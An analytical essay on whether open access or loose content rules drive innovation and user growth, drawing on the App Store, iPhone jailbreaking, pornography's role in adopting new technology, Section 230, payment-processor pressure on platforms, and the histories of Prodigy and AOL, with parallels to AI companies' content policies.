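The study may overstate the effect of openness, because owners chose when to open their systems and may have done so just as demand was about to rise. Its count of new devices also gives a slightly thinner organizer the same weight as a completely new kind of machine. But data on 21 systems over 15 years are better evidence than one famous success.

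The result concerns the freedom to build hardware. It isn't evidence about the effect of loose content rules, because the owners of these systems didn't police what people wrote on them.

The distinction between access and control carries over to AI. An AI company grants access when it lets outside developers connect their products to its model over the internet, and it gives up control when it releases open weights. If assistants resemble handhelds, access alone would bring most of the new products. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a company that sells access to its model usually also restricts what the resulting products may do, so its content rules can also limit what people can build. If it forbids sexual content, for example, a developer can't build a romance-writing tool on it.

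### The App Store

Karhu, Gustafsson and Lyytinen (2018) make a similar distinction for newer platforms between opening access, through tools such as an app store, and opening the code. Apple's App Store is the best-known example of giving outside developers access without control, and it counts against the idea that they only build where nobody can turn them down.

Apple didn't originally want outside programs on the iPhone. "We define everything that is on the phone," Jobs said when he introduced it, and he warned that a phone with three added apps might no longer make calls. Nine months later he announced that outsiders could write programs for it. The App Store opened in July 2008. Developers had to register with Apple, submit every app for review and sell through the store. They wrote hundreds of thousands of apps in less than four years.

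Of the five qualities of a generative system, the App Store was weak on access, because Apple could refuse anyone, but very strong on passing work to other people. A developer could reach millions of customers who already had a way to pay and could install an app by tapping a button. Apple's review of apps probably helped too, since people who had learned not to run strangers' programs on a PC could assume that Apple had checked these. A restriction that takes some freedom from developers can also bring them more customers, and many developers seem to have found the extra customers worth the lost freedom.

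Apple's app review kept out apps that customers may have wanted. Apple rejected an app by the political cartoonist Mark Fiore under a rule against ridiculing public figures, and reconsidered only after he won a Pulitzer Prize in 2010. It also kept out Google Voice, a calling service, for more than a year, saying it duplicated features of the iPhone. A company that reviews apps to protect its customers can use the same power against competitors.

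These refusals became public because developers had already built the apps and complained. Nobody knows how many others dropped an idea because they expected Apple to reject it. The number of apps in the store doesn't measure this loss, because a hundred thousand games and calculators don't replace one important app that developers were afraid to build.

Zittrain anticipated the App Store and described such products as "contingently generative", meaning that outsiders can build on them for as long as the owner allows it. The App Store therefore disproves the strong version of the openness claim, that people can invent only where they don't need permission, but the worry that the owner may later withdraw permission remains.

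### Features that came first on modified iPhones

Within months of the iPhone's release in 2007, programmers had found ways to run their own software on it without Apple's permission, a practice known as jailbreaking. By the end of October, more than 100,000 owners had reportedly modified their phones.

Modified iPhones had apps before the App Store existed. iDevice.ro's *13 iOS functions that Apple borrowed from others* (2011) also lists copy and paste, folders and support for Bluetooth keyboards among the features that modified phones had first. Gadget Hacks' *60 iOS Features Apple Stole from Jailbreakers* adds quick replies to messages, a camera shortcut on the lock screen and screen recording. SBSettings, a popular modification, let people change common settings with a swipe. Cult of Mac noted that Apple's Control Center, introduced with iOS 7 in 2013, did nearly the same thing.

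The titles of these lists overstate the evidence, because a modification that came before Apple's version of a feature doesn't prove that Apple copied it. Personal computers had offered copy and paste for decades, so Apple hardly needed hobbyists to suggest it. Cult of Mac concedes that Apple could have taken another feature, switching between apps as if they were cards, from webOS, a rival phone system. The lists also leave out the modifications that Apple ignored, which probably far outnumbered the ones it adopted.

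Apps themselves are the most convincing example. In the summer of 2007, programmers who modified iPhones showed that outside software could run on them and that people wanted it, and in October Apple announced plans to allow it. But Apple was also hearing complaints from developers who had never modified a phone, and it may already have been planning the change.

Still, the order of events fits one possibility raised at the start, that tinkerers work out what a product is for and a stricter company then spreads the idea. A jailbreaker could try a feature without convincing a manager that millions of people would like it. Apple could then make it reliable and put it on every phone. Most iPhone owners never modified their phones and got these features from Apple. The tinkerers needed a phone they could change, and looser rules about pornography or insults would not have helped them develop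 folders or copy and paste.

### Did pornography drive new technology?

Most of the evidence so far is about the freedom to build. People who want looser content rules often point instead to pornography, which they say drove the adoption of home video and the web.

The historian Jonathan Coopersmith (2000) argues in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* that pornography played a significant part in spreading video recorders, camcorders, the internet and Minitel, a French network of home terminals that came before the web. New machines are expensive at first, and most people wait for the price to fall. Pornography gave some customers a reason to buy early, because they could watch it at home, more privately and conveniently than in a cinema.

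American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* dates pornography's influence on technology to the second half of the twentieth century, when taboos relaxed. Before then, pornographers used each new medium without doing much to shape it. The article mentions a London dealer arrested in 1874 with 130,000 photographs.

Coopersmith's account does not go as far as the popular claim that VHS beat Betamax, Sony's rival videotape format, because Sony kept pornography off its tapes. That claim is doubtful, since adult films were available on Betamax too. VHS also had more ordinary advantages. Its early tapes could record for two hours, long enough for most films, while the first Betamax tapes held one. JVC, which developed VHS, licensed it to many manufacturers, whose competition helped to bring down prices. JVC's licensing is a case of granting access, so the VHS story may be better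 evidence for the freedom to build than for loose content rules.

Even the more careful claim is hard to test, because early customers had several reasons to buy. Suppose a manufacturer has to sell 100,000 recorders before it can afford to cut the price. If 60,000 people buy one to record television and 50,000 buy one to watch adult films, neither group is large enough alone, so either pornography or television could be said to have made the difference. A better test would be whether video recorders spread more slowly in countries that banned adult tapes than in similar countries that allowed them.

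Coopersmith's argument is also about adoption rather than invention. Engineers developed the video recorder to record and play television, and people who bought one for adult films helped pay for a machine that others had designed. Sexual content can lead to inventions indirectly, for instance if a company needs a discreet way to take payments, but that depends on what its programmers build.

This history is some evidence that a permissive AI company will attract early customers who will pay for erotica while the product is still expensive or unfamiliar. It is much weaker evidence that the company will discover other uses before its stricter competitors do. NovelAI, which has loose rules but offers its model only through a website, is well placed to attract those early customers. DeepSeek's R1 refuses or deflects many political questions, but anyone can download it and build something new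 on it.

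## The case that gatekeepers set the limits, whatever users prefer

According to the third account of the historical record, a service's content rules follow the demands of gatekeepers and depend little on its users' tastes. For example, even if customers are willing to pay for erotica, a bank or card network can refuse to process the payments, and a court or regulator can penalise the seller.

This would help explain, better than the first account does, why Facebook planned to spend so much on moderation even though hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2019 that the company would spend $3.7 billion on moderation, or 5% of its revenue. Facebook may have hoped to attract new users that way, but it may also have been trying to satisfy somebody other than its users.

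Cases in which a gatekeeper's demands changed but users' tastes didn't can help show whether gatekeepers set the limits. American law provides an early example, because the legal risk of moderating changed twice in about a year.

### How the law first punished moderation and then protected it

Under American defamation law, a newspaper that prints a false and damaging statement is generally as liable for it as the person who made it. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew about the statement or had reason to know. When people began suing online services, the courts had to decide whether a service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

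CompuServe, a subscription service, carried a newsletter called Rumorville, which described a competitor as a "new start-up scam", and the competitor sued CompuServe. An outside firm had uploaded the newsletter directly to CompuServe's computers, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reproduced in Seltzer's *Software & Internet Law*, a federal court compared the service to a library and dismissed the claim because CompuServe hadn't known what the newsletter said.

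Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and volunteers and contractors called Board Leaders could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994, someone wrote on its financial bulletin board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed criminal fraud. Two of the firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, but the brokerage sued Prodigy over the post for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Judge Ain (1995) ruled that Prodigy had become a publisher, like a newspaper, by choosing to control what people posted.

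Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, who would also have had to know which accusations were false. Stopping moderation was a cheaper way to avoid being treated as a publisher.

Ain did not think services would do that. He reasoned that if families wanted a moderated service, the market could pay Prodigy for the extra legal risk. This is a version of the moderation claim, but it was never properly tested. Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit in late October 1995 (RCFP, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995), and Congress changed the law a few months later.

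Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden thought it absurd to punish a company for trying to keep offensive material away from children. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Short History of Online Free Speech, Part I* (2019), the House passed their amendment by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the law's two main protections are that a service is not legally the publisher of information others provided, and that it is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The congressional report on the law said that one purpose was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

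Courts soon read the first protection broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Kenneth Zeran could not sue AOL over hoax advertisements that gave out his phone number, even though he had told AOL about them. In most cases, a service could now moderate a lot or hardly at all without being liable for what its users posted.

The exceptions to Section 230 include federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. But most lawful pornography falls outside them, so fear of American lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason so many platforms ban it. If gatekeepers are responsible for these bans, they are probably private companies.

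Defending a lawsuit costs a service money even if it eventually wins. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal when a lower court refused it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will take down more posts to avoid such cases. A small forum may not be able to afford a long case the way Meta can.

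### What is settled about text written by AI

It is largely unsettled whether Section 230 protects an AI assistant's answers. The law covers information that somebody else provided, but an assistant composes its own answers. The user's request shapes those answers, so a company can argue that the user is partly responsible. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the law "almost certainly" didn't protect such text, but acknowledged that no court had definitively decided the question. Lawler (2025) reports that OpenAI nevertheless invoked Section 230 when the family of Adam Raine sued. Raine was a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

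Judges have mostly decided the early chatbot cases on other grounds. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that a Florida court let a case against Character.AI proceed because the company plausibly had a duty to protect users from foreseeable harm. In Georgia, OpenAI defeated a defamation claim partly because it had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. Prodigy's precautions, by contrast, had counted against it. But precautions don't guarantee an early dismissal. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a defamation suit over Google's Bard chatbot continue under ordinary defamation law (Claims Journal, 2026).

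Using AI affects a company's Section 230 protection less when the company uses it only to remove posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it moderated this way. But a court refused Meta the protection in a case where its AI had allegedly helped write advertisements. Meta still won because federal securities law blocked the claims, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

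An AI company may be held responsible for its assistant's words, so it has a reason, which a forum's owner lacks, to refuse some requests. Legislators can also ban a use directly. Minnesota has a law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, and in September 2026 a judge declined to suspend it while xAI challenges it, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages On*.

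### Two economic models of moderation

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) finds that the link between advertising and strict moderation is more complicated than many people assume. The usual assumption is that advertisers make a platform strict, which would mean that a subscription service could be more relaxed. The paper uses a model in which advertisers don't care about content at all.

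In the model, each user has a position on a scale from 0, the mildest, to 1, the most extreme. Users post material as extreme as they are, and more extreme users get more pleasure from posting. The strength of this effect is *α*. Each user also gets a value *v* from reading, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cutoff and removes all users above it, along with their posts.

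Suppose *v* is 0.32 and *α* is 0.1. Without moderation, the mildest 51% of people find the platform so unpleasant that they stay away. If a platform funded by advertising removes the most extreme 20%, everyone else joins, and its audience grows from 49% of the population to 80%. A stricter cutoff would exclude more users without attracting any milder ones, so a platform whose revenue depends on its number of users removes only that 20%.

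At that cutoff, though, the mildest user gets no benefit from the platform, so they will join if it is free but won't pay. A subscription platform has to be pleasant enough that people will pay for it. In this example, its best cutoff removes the most extreme 54% of people, leaving fewer users, all of whom pay.

Liu and colleagues predict that platforms with advertising will moderate more often than subscription platforms, but that subscription platforms will be stricter when they do moderate. Mild users are less willing to pay for an unpleasant site, and the users who remain are harder to offend, so removing extreme posts does less to attract customers to a subscription platform. They also predict that neither kind of platform will moderate if people care much more about posting than reading.

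To check this, the researchers looked at the rules of 103 social media platforms. Only two didn't moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms with advertising tended to have less restrictive rules than those with subscriptions. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary, and written rules may differ from what moderators do. But in the model, an ad-funded platform moderates only to attract users, so the fact that such a platform moderates doesn't by itself show that advertisers demanded it.

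In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2024) consider advertisers who do care about content, and study only platforms funded by advertising. Stricter rules lower advertisers' risk of appearing beside something embarrassing, but may also reduce the number of people they reach if users liked the restricted material.

For example, suppose an advertiser earns one cent per user on a platform with 1,000 users, or $10, but loses $4 through damage to its reputation, leaving $6 before paying for the advertisement. If a ban prevents the damage but drives away 290 users, the advertiser has $7.10, so it prefers the smaller audience. If the damage were only $2, it would have $8 without the ban and prefer the larger audience.

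A platform may not moderate at all if users strongly like the material and advertisers lose little from it. If users hardly care but advertisers have a lot to lose, the platform tends to remove more than is best for everyone overall, and the third account is most convincing in this case. Madio and Quinn also find that competition for users tends to make platforms more lenient, so a gatekeeper's influence may depend on how easily users can go elsewhere.

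A service can sometimes escape one gatekeeper by changing how it earns money. After large brands stopped advertising on YouTube because of the videos their ads ran beside, YouTube tightened its rules. Some video makers then put more effort into Patreon, where viewers pay them directly. This made them less dependent on advertisers but more dependent on payment processors.

### When a ban pays

Suppose a service permits sexual material. If it banned the material, it would lose a share *s* of its revenue because some users would leave. If it kept permitting the material, it would lose a share *b* because gatekeepers would withdraw. The ban pays when *b* is greater than *s*.

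Visits to Tumblr fell by about 29% in the months after its 2018 ban on adult material, so let *s* be 0.29, assuming revenue falls as much as visits. A service earning $100 would keep $71 after a ban. If advertisers are the only gatekeepers who object and they withdraw 10% of revenue, *b* is 0.10 and the service keeps $90 by permitting the material, so it has no financial reason for a ban.

Now suppose an app store threatens to remove the service's app. If 60% of revenue comes through the app, and half of that comes from people who won't switch to the website, removal costs $30. Advertisers take a tenth of the remaining $70, which leaves $63. So *b* has risen from 0.10 to 0.37, and the ban now pays, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

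A service that earns only 20% of its revenue through the app could ignore the threat. Even if it lost all of that revenue and a tenth of the rest, it would keep $72 of every $100, slightly more than with a ban. At the other extreme, a service that can collect money only through card payments would lose nearly all its revenue if the card networks dropped it, so *b* would be close to 1.

Users' preferences therefore matter in most cases, because they determine *s*. If the ban in the first example cost the service half of its revenue, it would do better to lose its app. A gatekeeper can decide almost regardless of what users prefer only when *b* is close to 1.

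The example leaves out any new users the ban might attract, who would make the ban more profitable. It also leaves out the cost of enforcement and the harmless posts that would be removed by mistake. Finally, it assumes that the service would certainly be removed if it permitted the material. If the company thought the chance of that was only 50%, permitting the material would bring in $76.50 on average, more than the ban would, although a company with large debts might not want to take the risk.

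Perhaps the most important omission is that a service has more than two choices. It can hide sexual material in its app but keep it on its website, require users to switch it on, or bargain with the gatekeeper.

### Card networks as moderators

In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote about videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, a pornography site where anyone could upload a video. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. Pornhub then removed every video from uploaders whose identity it had not verified, around ten million videos and most of its collection. Many of them were probably lawful, but the site could not show who had made them or whether the people in them had consented. Pornhub survived, partly because it also earned money from advertising.

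OnlyFans, where subscribers pay performers directly, had fewer options. On August 19, 2021, it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material starting in October. Its founder, Tim Stokely, blamed banks that had refused to handle the company's business. Many performers protested that they had built the site and would lose their income. On August 25, the company suspended the ban, saying it had obtained the assurances it needed.

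OnlyFans would have lost much of its business without sexual material and nearly all of it without banks. Once the banks were willing to stay, the company no longer had a reason to ban the material. Subscribers' preferences can't have changed much in the six days between the ban's announcement and its reversal. But the protests may have helped persuade the banks, so the episode doesn't show that users had no influence.

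In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed many titles. Its owner, Valve, added a rule against content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The rule didn't list everything those companies object to, so a developer couldn't easily know in advance what was safe to make.

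Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Many of the hidden games had nothing to do with rape or incest, so this was overblocking on a large scale. A small company that could lose its ability to take payments within days doesn't have time to check thousands of games first.

Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required restrictions on the shops. Valve replied that the pressure had come through its payment processors and their banks, which had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts may be true. If each company in the chain guesses what the next will tolerate and is a little more cautious than that, the final rule can be stricter than any of them asked for.

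The same pressure had already reached AI. Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images, many of them sexual. It tightened its rules in the spring of 2025 to satisfy payment companies, but its card processor still dropped it in May. Civitai kept its adult section and asked customers to pay in other ways. It also banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies. Users could still run any model they had already downloaded. A card network can put a website out of business, but it has much less influence over open weights once people have copies.

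All of these disputes concerned sexual material. Card networks have shown much less interest in swearing, insults or cruel jokes, so the third account may explain a service's rules on pornography but not its other rules. The cases are also well known because a gatekeeper and a service clashed. A service that never hosted the material because its customers didn't want it would not have made the news.

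### Whose opinion gatekeepers follow

Defenders of the moderation claim can reply that gatekeepers respond to the public too. Visa and Mastercard handled Pornhub's payments for years and stopped only after a newspaper column caused an outcry. Advertisers avoid certain videos because they think their customers would be offended. In a survey that Liu and colleagues cite, 80% of people wanted social media sites to remove hate speech and 66% wanted depictions of sexual acts removed. A payment company that avoids pornography may be doing what most people want.

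This probably explains why gatekeepers object to some things and not others, but the public is not the same as a service's users. Most people who wanted the games removed from Steam had presumably never considered buying them, and the people who had bought them had no say in the campaign. When users did organize, with petitions and calls to the card companies, they too treated the payment companies as the gatekeepers who could change the rules.

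About a week after hiding its adult games, Itch.io began restoring the free ones to its search results, while many of the paid ones stayed hidden. Public opinion is a harder way to explain this step, because people who disapprove of a game about incest are unlikely to object less if it is free. Card networks, however, handle payments only for the paid games.

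## Did the early online services win by moderating?

In July 1994 the online service Prodigy had more than twice as many customers as AOL, but by the end of 1995 AOL had almost three times as many as Prodigy. Prodigy had the stricter rules, so this comparison favors looser rules. But AOL had rules too, and for years it kept far more customers than the companies that simply connected people to the web. Differences in price and features could explain these results just as well as differences in rules.

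CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL were *walled gardens*, services whose owner decides which content and applications customers can reach. Customers dialled in by modem to use news, shopping, email and discussion boards that the company had built or chosen. CompuServe opened to the public in 1979 and attracted mostly business and technical users. Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and the retailer Sears, began in 1988 and aimed at families. AOL, which took that name in 1989, also tried to attract people who knew little about computers. The web, by contrast, had no owner, and anyone with an internet connection could read it or publish on it.

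The 1994 customer numbers below come from *America Online Inc*, a business-school case study (Stohr, Viswanathan and White, 1999). The December 1995 numbers are estimates that the journalist Simson Garfinkel published in *Internet Underground* magazine (1996).

| | Prodigy | CompuServe | AOL | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for posts | Editors read every public message first (1991); a filter for seven obscene words (1996) | Contractors managed each forum (early 1990s) | Volunteers patrolled public chat rooms but not private ones (1990s) | Each site set its own |
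| Live chat | From 1994, with interruptions | From 1980 | By 1991 | On separate sites and programs |
| Price | $12.95 a month (1991); hourly fees for popular features (1993) | $6 to $12.50 an hour (1990) | $9.95 a month for five hours, then $3.50 an hour (1994); $19.95 a month (December 1996) | Often $19.95 a month, paid to an internet provider (1996) |
| Customers, July 1994 | 2 million | 1.7 million | 900,000 | Over 3 million internet users |
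| Customers, December 1995 | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 4 million | No comparable count |
| Later | IBM and Sears sold it (1996) | 2.3 million when AOL agreed to buy it (1997) | 17 million (1999) | About 70 million US internet users, including AOL's (1999) |

Nobody audited these numbers, and the companies may not have counted the same thing. In December 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Network Users Attempt a Mutiny* reported that Prodigy had 650,000 subscribers. A few months later, the reporter Adam Gaffin (1991) put the figure at just over 400,000 households in *Prodigy*. One subscription covered up to six family members, according to another Christian Science Monitor report (1990), so a switch from counting people to counting accounts could explain some of Prodigy's apparent decline after 1994.

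### Prodigy's editors

Prodigy pre-screened its public boards. Software searched each message for forbidden words, and then several dozen employees, called editors, decided whether to post it. Gaffin reports that this sometimes took 40 hours. At that speed, an exchange of five messages would have lasted more than eight days.

Overblocking was common. Dog owners could not write "bitch", and people interested in botany complained that they could not discuss pussy willows. Coin collectors could not list coins they wanted to swap, because Prodigy considered that commercial activity. The editors were also inconsistent. One collector, Herb Rothman, told Gaffin that when they rejected a message, he would resubmit it several times and it often got through.

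The novelist Orson Scott Card liked the idea of message-board editors, because they spared readers other people's private chatter. But in *Censoring the fun out of Prodigy?* (1991), he objected to how Prodigy's editors did the job. A Prodigy employee proudly told him that the service had posted more than 26,000 of just over 28,000 messages, which means it had rejected about one in fourteen. The rejected messages included entries in a popular game of writing twelve-word love stories. The editors ended the game because the board was "not meant to be used for posting original literature". Card predicted that the best conversationalists would move to another service.

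Prodigy also closed whole discussions. In December 1989 it removed its mental-health board after gay members and religious fundamentalists argued there, and in 1990 it ended discussions of homosexuality and abortion, which a spokesman said had run their course. Michael Banks, who wrote a history of online services, says in *Prodigy* that the company banned negative comments about advertisers and later all public comments about them.

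Despite all this checking, Prodigy posted messages that many families would have found much worse than dog breeders' terms. In 1991 the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors hate groups, found messages on Prodigy's boards that described the Holocaust as "fantasy and exaggeration". Time reported that Prodigy first defended such comments as free expression and then announced a ban on "blatant expressions of bigotry". Searching for a forbidden word is easier than recognizing a hateful argument in polite language, so a service can annoy its customers with strict rules and still fail to protect them from abuse.

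### The protest over email

Members who could not hold a discussion on the boards often continued it by email, which federal law barred Prodigy from monitoring. Rothman started a weekly newsletter for collectors and gained 1,500 readers. After Prodigy closed the mental-health board, another member, Solon Owens, ran a mailing list that grew from 10 people to 120.

Prodigy had expected households to send only a few emails a month. It charged a flat fee and hoped to make its money from advertising and shopping, so heavy email use added to its costs but not its income. A fifth of its users were sending 90% of the messages. In 1990 it announced that from January 1991 members would pay 25 cents for every message beyond 30 a month. If each copy counted as a message, writing to 120 people every week would have cost Owens about $112 a month on top of his $12.95 subscription. He moved to GEnie, a rival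 service owned by General Electric.

Protesters wrote to other members and to Prodigy's advertisers. The company closed 13 accounts, including that of Henry Niman, a researcher who found out when he tried to pay his bills through the service. It also barred members from emailing advertisers about anything except orders and products. Gaffin wrote a news story about the closures. According to his introduction to it, reposted in *Even commercial service providers engage in censorship* (Goodfellow, 1990), Prodigy restored nine protesters' accounts after the story ran, then closed them again a few days later.

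The protest brought Prodigy much bad publicity but only a small measurable loss. Its leaders claimed 20,000 supporters, or about 5% of Prodigy's households. GEnie said it had gained several thousand disgruntled Prodigy users and opened a forum for them called "Prodigy Refugees". Prodigy said it was still adding thousands of members a month.

### The company's defence

Prodigy compared itself to a family newspaper, which chooses what to print. Its boards had no restricted areas, so a child who logged on could read any of them. The company's communications director, Geoffrey Moore, defended "a value system that reflects the culture of millions of American families" in a New York Times column. He added that people who wanted racier conversation could find it on other services.

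Some customers agreed with Prodigy. Jan Salamone, a subscriber in Massachusetts, wrote to congratulate the company and asked why the protesters stayed if they disliked the service so much. Most of the complaints came from people who wrote a lot of messages. Someone who used Prodigy to check the weather and stock prices would hardly have noticed the editors.

Concern for children doesn't explain everything Prodigy did, however. It opened boards for adult topics, called "Frank Discussions", and kept minors out by checking credit cards, but it closed the boards within two months. Kara Swisher's *aol.com* (1998), in the chapter *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat*, attributes the decision to Prodigy's owners, IBM and Sears, which thought the boards too racy. The credit-card check already kept most children out, so the owners were probably also protecting their own reputations.

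### AOL's public and private rooms

AOL's chat rooms let people type to each other live, under screen names that hid who they were. The company created some rooms, on subjects such as needlework. Members could create others, which appeared on a public list and held up to 23 people. They could also open unlisted private rooms, which only people who knew the room's name could enter.

Volunteers called guides patrolled AOL's public rooms, and members who broke the rules could lose their accounts. It did not send guides into private rooms and investigated one only if somebody complained. Swisher writes that neither CompuServe nor Prodigy had an equivalent.

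The public rooms were not entirely wholesome either. A sidebar to Garfinkel's article repeats critics' claims that AOL kept a secret list of words and topics banned from public postings, including "submissive" and cross-dressing. But Swisher found public rooms named "submissive men" and "crossdressers2". Either AOL enforced the list loosely or the critics had exaggerated it. In *Keyword*, Rose (1996) compared AOL to a suburban mall, clean and calm unless a visitor strayed into "the wrong chat room late at night".

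AOL's executives chose this arrangement knowing that some members would misuse it. In December 1991, when AOL had about 150,000 subscribers, a San Francisco television station told the company that members were trading child pornography. AOL called the FBI and decided to cooperate with investigators who had court orders, but it didn't start monitoring private rooms. Steve Case, who ran the company, compared AOL to Federal Express, which knows that some customers ship drugs but doesn't open every package.

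AOL also had a financial reason to leave the chat rooms alone. According to Swisher, chat made up a quarter of members' time online for much of AOL's history, and until December 1996 most members paid by the hour. Some regularly paid more than $300 a month.

Nobody knows how much of this chat was sexual. In October 1996 Rolling Stone estimated that AOL had been earning up to $7 million a month from sex chat that spring, assuming half of all chat was about sex. Case told the magazine the share was less than half. If it was a quarter, the same method gives $3.5 million. AOL's subscription revenue averaged about $83 million a month in the year to June 1996, so even the higher estimate was about a twelfth of that revenue.

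A senior Prodigy executive nevertheless told Swisher that AOL's chat policy was the reason it had eight million members while Prodigy had "faded to a shadow of its former self". The executive knew the business well, but may have found it more comfortable to blame the owners' prudishness than Prodigy's own mistakes with prices and technology.

### Why AOL overtook Prodigy

Prodigy grew quickly while its editors were reading every message, and its customer numbers fell after it had relaxed its screening. Jacobson (1996), then the company's general counsel, says in *Prodigy* that the company no longer screened messages by hand in October 1994, when the posts that led to the Stratton Oakmont case appeared. These dates don't fit a simple story in which strict rules drove customers away. The earlier rules could still have hurt Prodigy later, if the most entertaining members left and the boards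 slowly became dull, as Card had predicted.

The low flat fee had helped Prodigy grow. An analyst told The Christian Science Monitor in 1990 that people disliked feeling that "the clock is ticking". In the summer of 1993 Prodigy began charging by the hour for several popular features, including its message boards. Tens of thousands of members left, and the company later withdrew the charges. Prodigy still had about two million customers a year later, so the charges probably hurt it without being the main cause of its decline.

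Prodigy was late to offer chat partly because of its moderation policy. Unlike a message board, a live conversation doesn't work if an editor has to read each message first, so Prodigy had to give up checking everything in advance. It opened chat rooms in 1994 at no extra charge. Banks says that thousands of people stayed connected for eight or ten hours a day, that the telecommunications bills shocked the management, and that Prodigy closed the rooms. Its editors also disliked the conversations, but the bills would have been a reason to close the rooms whatever people discussed.

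Because of how the two services were priced, an extra hour of chat earned AOL about $3 but only added to Prodigy's costs. The companies' attitudes to conversation therefore reflected their prices as well as their values, and it is hard to say how much of AOL's success came from its looser rules.

Live chat and a family image were not enough for CompuServe to beat AOL. CompuServe had offered chat since 1980 and never read every message in advance, but it charged more per hour than AOL and made customers pay for its graphical software, while AOL gave its own away. In March 1996 CompuServe also launched Wow!, a flat-rate service for families and beginners, but by November it had announced that it would close the service.

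AOL's marketing probably explains more of its growth. From 1993 it mailed out free disks with its software and a trial membership, and put them in magazines, shops and cereal boxes. AOL gained about 3.1 million customers between July 1994 and December 1995, while Prodigy lost about 600,000. Even if all of them had joined AOL, they would have made up only a fifth of its growth. These are net figures, and many more people may have switched in both directions. Still, most of AOL's new customers must not have come from Prodigy, and a large share had probably never used an online service. People who installed AOL from a free disk probably didn't compare its policy on private rooms with Prodigy's.

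Private chat could also have helped by keeping people on the service and bringing in money for more disks. In the summer of 1996, AOL was spending $210 to $240 per net new member. At its rates then, a member who spent 100 hours online in a month paid about $256. Someone who chatted that much therefore brought in enough each month to recruit another member, before the cost of running the network.

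AOL's own flat rate can't explain why it overtook Prodigy, because the flat rate came a year later. AOL already had seven million subscribers when it made the change in December 1996. The flat rate helped keep them, since internet providers, Microsoft's online service and CompuServe had all introduced flat rates earlier that year. AOL's members spent 45 million hours online in September and 102 million in December. The network couldn't handle the traffic, and users in three states sued because they couldn't connect.

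### How AOL lost its lead

The web threatened AOL years before AOL declined. By 1996 small companies across the country were selling internet access, and large telephone companies had joined them. An analyst told Garfinkel that online services and internet services might be the same thing within about two years. Rose cites a survey in which nearly half of connected households used an internet provider and 35% used an online service, a reversal of the figures from six months earlier.

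AOL survived this by becoming an internet provider itself. From 1995, its members could reach the open web without leaving the service. By 1999, according to a survey cited by Stohr and colleagues, 55% of American homes with internet access got it through AOL. PC World's reviewers ranked it fifteenth among providers, and it cost slightly more than most of its competitors. Millions of people were evidently willing to pay more for a service that was familiar and easy to install.

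The walled garden lost its value sooner. The number of websites grew from 23,500 in 1995 to more than two million in 1998, according to The Nation's *America Online*. The theatre magazine Playbill closed its AOL channel in 1997 because its readers on AOL couldn't talk to its readers on Prodigy, and it opened a website with forums that anyone with a browser could use. The move is an argument for the freedom to build, since Playbill wanted to reach everybody without building a separate forum for each company's customers and had no need for looser content rules.

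The flat rate also weakened AOL's moderation. About 13,000 volunteers once helped run its chat rooms and boards in exchange for free subscriptions. A subscription could be worth hundreds of dollars a month before December 1996, when the flat rate cut its value to $19.95 a month. Volunteers protested, and in 1999 some former volunteers sued for back wages. The Nation says the rooms and forums declined after the volunteers left. This decline is consistent with the moderation claim, although people were also finding other places to talk.

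Faster connections then took away AOL's main business. AOL sold access over ordinary telephone lines, while cable and telephone companies sold *broadband*, an always-on connection many times faster. In 1999 AOL had almost no broadband service of its own. By 2004, 39% of American internet users had broadband at home and no longer needed AOL to connect.

AOL's merger with Time Warner, a media company that owned cable networks, was announced in January 2000 and completed a year later. It might have solved this problem, but AOL remained mostly a dial-up service. Many of its advertisers were internet start-ups that failed when the stock market bubble burst, and regulators later charged the company with inflating its advertising revenue. The merger made AOL's decline more expensive for its shareholders, but customers would have wanted faster connections anyway. These causes had little to do with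 what AOL allowed people to say.

### What the private rooms can explain

AOL's history is good evidence that a mass-market service can moderate its public areas and leave people mostly alone in private. Millions of families joined even though newspapers had reported on what went on in some of its chat rooms. AOL let parents limit what their children could reach, and an adult who never looked for a private room could easily forget they existed. Prodigy was therefore wrong if it thought a service had to check every message to attract families.

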